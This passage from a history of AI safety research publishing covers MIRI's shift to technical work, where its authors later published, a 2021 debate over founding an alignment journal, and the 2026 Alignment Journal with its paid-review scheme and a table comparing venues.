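His last reason was that technical research got MIRI much more attention from academics. In 2011 he had hoped to win that attention by rewriting Yudkowsky's ideas in philosophers' vocabulary, but two years later he hoped to do it by changing MIRI's research topic. Christiano had already given a talk at Harvard on the mathematical result from MIRI's November 2012 workshop and was writing it up for a journal.

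The conversation also shows why MIRI's technical papers did not become machine learning papers. Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to AGI was probably a jumble of machine learning and narrow AI programs. MIRI did not study such systems, because he and Yudkowsky believed that an AI would be safe only if engineers designed it for safety from the beginning. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could later make a powerful system friendly if it had been built without that concern.

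Steinhardt disagreed and described a trade-off in which the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in a system's development engineers can apply the results. He also doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Amodei asked whether a vision system trained on data, like one Google might build, would be unsafe as part of a larger AI. Yudkowsky said he would be fairly happy to use one, since it only forms beliefs about what is in front of it. He was more worried about methods that choose actions by trial and error, especially if those actions include changing the AI's own code.

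Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano later wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with three co-authors. The paper set out problems that researchers could study in ordinary machine learning systems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase, and became one of the best-known papers of the deep-learning turn. MIRI published its work at the AGI conferences and AAAI workshops until 2016. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most new research private by default, largely giving up the academic attention that Muehlhauser had sought.

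### Where the authors published next

Tom Everitt, who had proved under what conditions an agent will keep its goals, joined DeepMind and began publishing at the main AI conferences. In 2017 he and four co-authors, including Orseau and Hutter, published a paper on corrupted reward signals at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. It continued the work on the delusion box, but in a model much closer to the standard one in reinforcement learning. In 2021 he published another paper at AAAI, on the incentives an agent's situation gives it.

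In 2018, Stuart Armstrong published a paper with Sören Mindermann at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They showed that nobody can infer what people want from their behaviour without making assumptions about how people go wrong. A chess player who keeps losing may want to win and play badly, or may want to lose and play well, and preferring the simpler explanation does not reveal which is true. The result applies directly to Dewey's value learners, because their rule for interpreting evidence has to contain such assumptions. Armstrong later co-founded a company, Aligned AI.

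Jessica Taylor left MIRI in 2017 and afterwards wrote mostly on LessWrong and her own blog. Roman Yampolskiy edited *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018) and wrote *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), both published by CRC Press. In 2018, Miles Brundage led a long report on the malicious use of AI, and he then worked on policy at OpenAI. He left in 2024 and said one reason was that he wanted more freedom to publish.

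Papers that stated a problem in terms of rewards and learning agents could go to machine learning conferences, as Everitt's and Armstrong's did. Policy papers didn't fit well there, and Brundage could reach officials faster with a report.

People who wanted to build AGI had less reason to leave the AGI conferences. Ben Goertzel wrote or co-wrote five of the 72 papers at AGI-25, two of them on how to give an AGI stable motives. Selmer Bringsjord, one of the firmest critics of the singularity, co-wrote two papers. Alexey Potapov, who had contributed to Müller's journal issue, co-wrote one on the role of large language models. Hutter had moved to DeepMind but still contributed to an AGI-25 paper that extends AIXI to a wider range of utility functions, much as Ring, Orseau and Dewey had in 2011.

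### The 2021 debate over a journal of AI alignment

Some research still had no obvious outlet after the move to machine learning. In January 2021 Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in computer science, proposed a new journal in *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of the subject. He complained that authors struggled to get informed criticism and that readers struggled to find good papers, since nobody collected the refereed ones in one place.

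Shimi wanted one editor from each large alignment group, along with some independent researchers. Each paper would go to at least one reviewer who worked on a different approach. Authors would explain how their research helps align AI and submit a separate document on any danger in publishing it. He rejected anonymous review because he thought it impossible in a small field. By the end of his doctorate, he said, he could usually tell who had reviewed his papers.

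Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, did not think a journal would bring many benefits yet. He cited the AGI community's publications as a warning. He had heard some safety researchers say that a paper published "at AGI" was probably not worth reading, and others recommend it as a place for work that could not get into "a real conference". He declined to name them. This is hearsay from an unknown number of people, who may have been judging the conferences rather than the journal, but it suggests that publishing in an AGI venue could hurt a paper's standing with the readers who mattered most to its author.

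Ryan Carey, who worked on AI safety at FHI, explained the problem in terms of prestige. He thought a journal's main purpose was to certify good work, which helps both the field and its researchers' careers. He wrote that publishing at NeurIPS or AAAI does this, unlike publishing in *Futures* or at AGI, and that a new journal would by default rank no higher than either of those. He thought a weak journal might do harm, and mentioned that people had criticised the *Journal of Causal Inference* on Twitter although its field was somewhat more advanced than AI safety.

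David Manheim, who had published in the specialist journal *Health Security*, warned that if safety researchers wrote for their own journal, mainstream AI researchers would see even less of their work. Narrow journals also score badly on the measures that universities use, so their authors would find it harder to get academic posts. Manheim doubted that a safety journal's reviews would be better than the informal comments researchers already exchanged. He suggested that anyone who went ahead should start an overlay journal, which reviews and recommends papers that remain on a public preprint server.

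Shimi replied that an alignment journal could accept extended versions of NeurIPS papers, as other computer science journals do with conference papers, so authors would not have to choose between the two. This answers the worry about careers fairly well but does less to reduce isolation, because the longer version would still mainly reach people who already worked on alignment.

His own main argument was that machine learning reviewers miss the point of alignment papers. He said he was assuming that they judged a paper by its short-term value to machine learning and mostly ignored whether it would help with more advanced systems, and he asked readers to correct him. Carey partly agreed and gave two examples of work that was very hard to publish: *Logical Induction*, which Taylor had co-written at MIRI, and *AI Safety via Debate*, a proposal to have two AIs argue in front of a human judge.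 He added that authors felt pressure to make their research look more conventional.

But Carey thought the conferences were improving quickly. Several had introduced keywords for AI safety, and papers submitted under them went to reviewers who were on average neutral or even vaguely sympathetic. About ten safety papers had got into leading outlets in the previous year. Their authors would be asked to review the next year's submissions under the same keywords, which would help more safety papers get in. If the best authors sent their work to a separate journal, this process would weaken just as it was starting to help.

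Carey expected the balance to change within one and a half to three years, and listed conditions that would persuade him:

- Safety researchers publish three to ten times as many papers a year as researchers on causal inference did in 2021.
- About three tenured professors at top-ten universities who are highly committed to the subject want to be editors, along with about three more who are mostly committed and have some 10,000 citations each.
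- More than 20 excellent papers a year fail to get into other leading AI outlets. He put the figure in 2021 at about two.
- There is a chance of more than 20 per cent that another group will start a worse journal within three years.

A journal limited to excellent papers that nobody else would publish could not have filled a single issue if Carey's figure of two was roughly right. That figure was too low if Shimi was right about reviewers, since authors who expect rejection may never write or submit the paper, but neither Carey nor Shimi had data on this.

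The exchange also included no citation counts that could test the low opinion of AGI publications. A fair test would compare safety papers from the AGI conferences with papers on the same problems at AAAI or NeurIPS, and even then a difference might only reflect where people look for papers. Some AGI papers, such as those on the delusion box and the basic AI drives, clearly influenced later research. But these are among the best in the series, so their influence is weak evidence of the average paper's quality.

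Another commenter thought the project faced a paradox. People worried about catastrophe often chose a subject because universities neglected it, so once the subject had enough prestige to support a journal, they and their funders would move to something more neglected. The argument has some force for small donors and independent researchers, but a problem can become respectable long before anyone solves it.

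An earlier proposal for a safety journal, in a LessWrong post titled *Idea*, had met similar doubts. Its author thought even a 10 per cent chance of success might justify the attempt. A commenter replied that a half-hearted attempt that failed would make it harder for anyone to try again, and that AI researchers might come to see safety as a fringe field with its own fringe journal.

### The Alignment Journal of 2026

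Five years after Shimi's post, another group started the Alignment Journal. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, gave much the same reasons as he had. In its first announcement, the team said it wanted work that deserves a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets, but that machine learning conferences are likely to reject because it does not improve scores on an accepted benchmark.

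The Alignment Journal's scope is narrower than its title suggests. It accepts theorems, formal frameworks and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong", along with experiments that test such claims. Each paper must make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The editors also want negative results, including attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a clear reason. *Corrigibility*, with its partly failed formula, fits this description. The editors will generally decline new benchmarks, position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and surveys that lack a deeper synthesis. For now they are also unlikely to review papers on governance, so *Racing to the Precipice* might have had to go elsewhere.

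A paper has to be correct, offer insight, and be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read at the time. Because of the last criterion, a referee could accept every proof in a paper and still recommend rejection.

The journal's most unusual feature is that it pays its reviewers. The Alignment Journal team planned to offer roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review, and gave this schedule as a possible starting point:

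| Part of the payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base rate | $100, plus $20 a page without appendices |
| Excellent review | Doubles the base rate |
| Early delivery | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
| Writing the reviewer abstract | $300 |

A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600 ($100 + $400 + $100). An excellent review delivered two weeks early, by the reviewer who also writes the abstract, would earn $1,500 ($1,000 + $200 + $300). The organisers considered an average of about $3,000 a paper reasonable because they estimated that a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

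They had tried a cheaper version of the payment scheme, at about $850 a paper, for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference. The conference deadline may explain the early speed just as well as the money does. Payment also has drawbacks. Editors might favour their friends, outsiders might see the scheme as a way for researchers to collect charitable money, and many government employees cannot accept a fee.

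Each accepted paper appears with a reviewer abstract, a summary of one to three paragraphs in which a reviewer explains what the paper contributes, who should read it and what its weaknesses are. Such guidance could have helped readers of the 2012 singularity symposium. Authors do not have to agree with the abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they and the editors cannot settle on a wording. Reviewers stay anonymous during the discussion, and the journal publishes their names by default when it accepts a paper.

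The plans meet some of the objections from 2021. Authors must post a preprint, as they would with an overlay journal, and they can submit a substantially extended version of a conference paper. The founders also recruited senior editors with standing in mainstream research, including the professors Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Andrew Saxe of University College London, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, now an associate professor at MIT. Carey's second condition was therefore at least nearly met, though about two years later than he had expected.

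Several of the people involved had written for the earlier venues or spoken at them. Hutter was one of the first four advisers, and Christiano, who had spoken at the 2016 AAAI workshop, joined the advisory board. Christiano and another adviser, Geoffrey Irving, had co-written *AI Safety via Debate*, one of the two papers Carey had described as hard to publish.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave additional support, and NTT Research gave in-kind help. Principles of Intelligence, a non-profit, is the parent organisation for now, but the founders expect the journal to become independent. Paid review makes it more expensive to run than a journal that relies on volunteers, so it will need new grants to last.

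In September 2026 the editors were inviting selected authors to submit, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. A journal at that stage has no citation record, so a young researcher who publishes there relies mainly on its editors' reputation.

### The venues compared

The shares below come from titles or main subjects and are approximate. A dash means that there is no reliable count.

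| Venue | Years | Format | Selection | Papers on AI risk | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International Journal of Futures Studies*; *Futures* | 1998; 2003 | Journal articles | Journal editors | One forecast in each | A philosophy journal reprinted the first in 2006 |
| *Journal of Transhumanism*, later *Journal of Evolution and Technology* | From 1998 | Online journal | Peer review; about 20% accepted | — | Now the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* |
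| *Utilitas* | 2003 | Journal article | Peer review | One, on existential risk in general | Continues as a journal of utilitarianism |
| AAAI symposium on machine ethics | 2005 | Small meeting | Organisers | None on catastrophe | AAAI ethics workshops from 2015 |
| *Global Catastrophic Risks* | 2008 | Edited book | Editors chose the authors | One chapter on AI | Readers credited it with drawing people to the field |
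| AGI conferences | From 2008 | Annual conference | Committee; 40% accepted in 2025 | 8% in 2012; 10% in 2025 | Nineteenth scheduled for July 2026 |
| *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* | From 2009 | Journal | Peer review; over 30% rejected | — | New issue in May 2026 |
| *Journal of Consciousness Studies* symposium | 2010–2012 | Target article and two special issues | Invited and submitted commentaries | 12% | Book in 2016; no further round |
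| *Minds and Machines* | 2012 | Journal article and themed issue | Referees | Two that year | Occasional papers on alignment |
| *Singularity Hypotheses* | 2012 | Edited book | Invitation and some peer review | At least 3 of 19 chapters | Debate mostly ended with the printed responses |
| AGI-Impacts and its journal issue | 2012–2014 | Conference and special issue | Double-blind; 11 of 39 accepted | Most of the nine articles | Book in 2016; no second conference |
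| AAAI symposium on safe motivational systems | 2014 | Small meeting | Organisers | — | No clear successor |
| AAAI ethics workshops | 2015–2017 | Workshop | Organisers | 36%, 36% and 10% | Became a full conference |
| AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society | From 2018 | Annual conference | Committee; 38% accepted in 2018 | — | Eighth meeting in 2025 |
| AAAI alignment track | From 2025 | Track at a main conference | Two rounds of review | — | Repeated for 2026 |
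| Alignment Journal | From 2026 | Online journal | Paid reviewers | Theory of alignment is its main subject | Open submissions planned for October 2026 |
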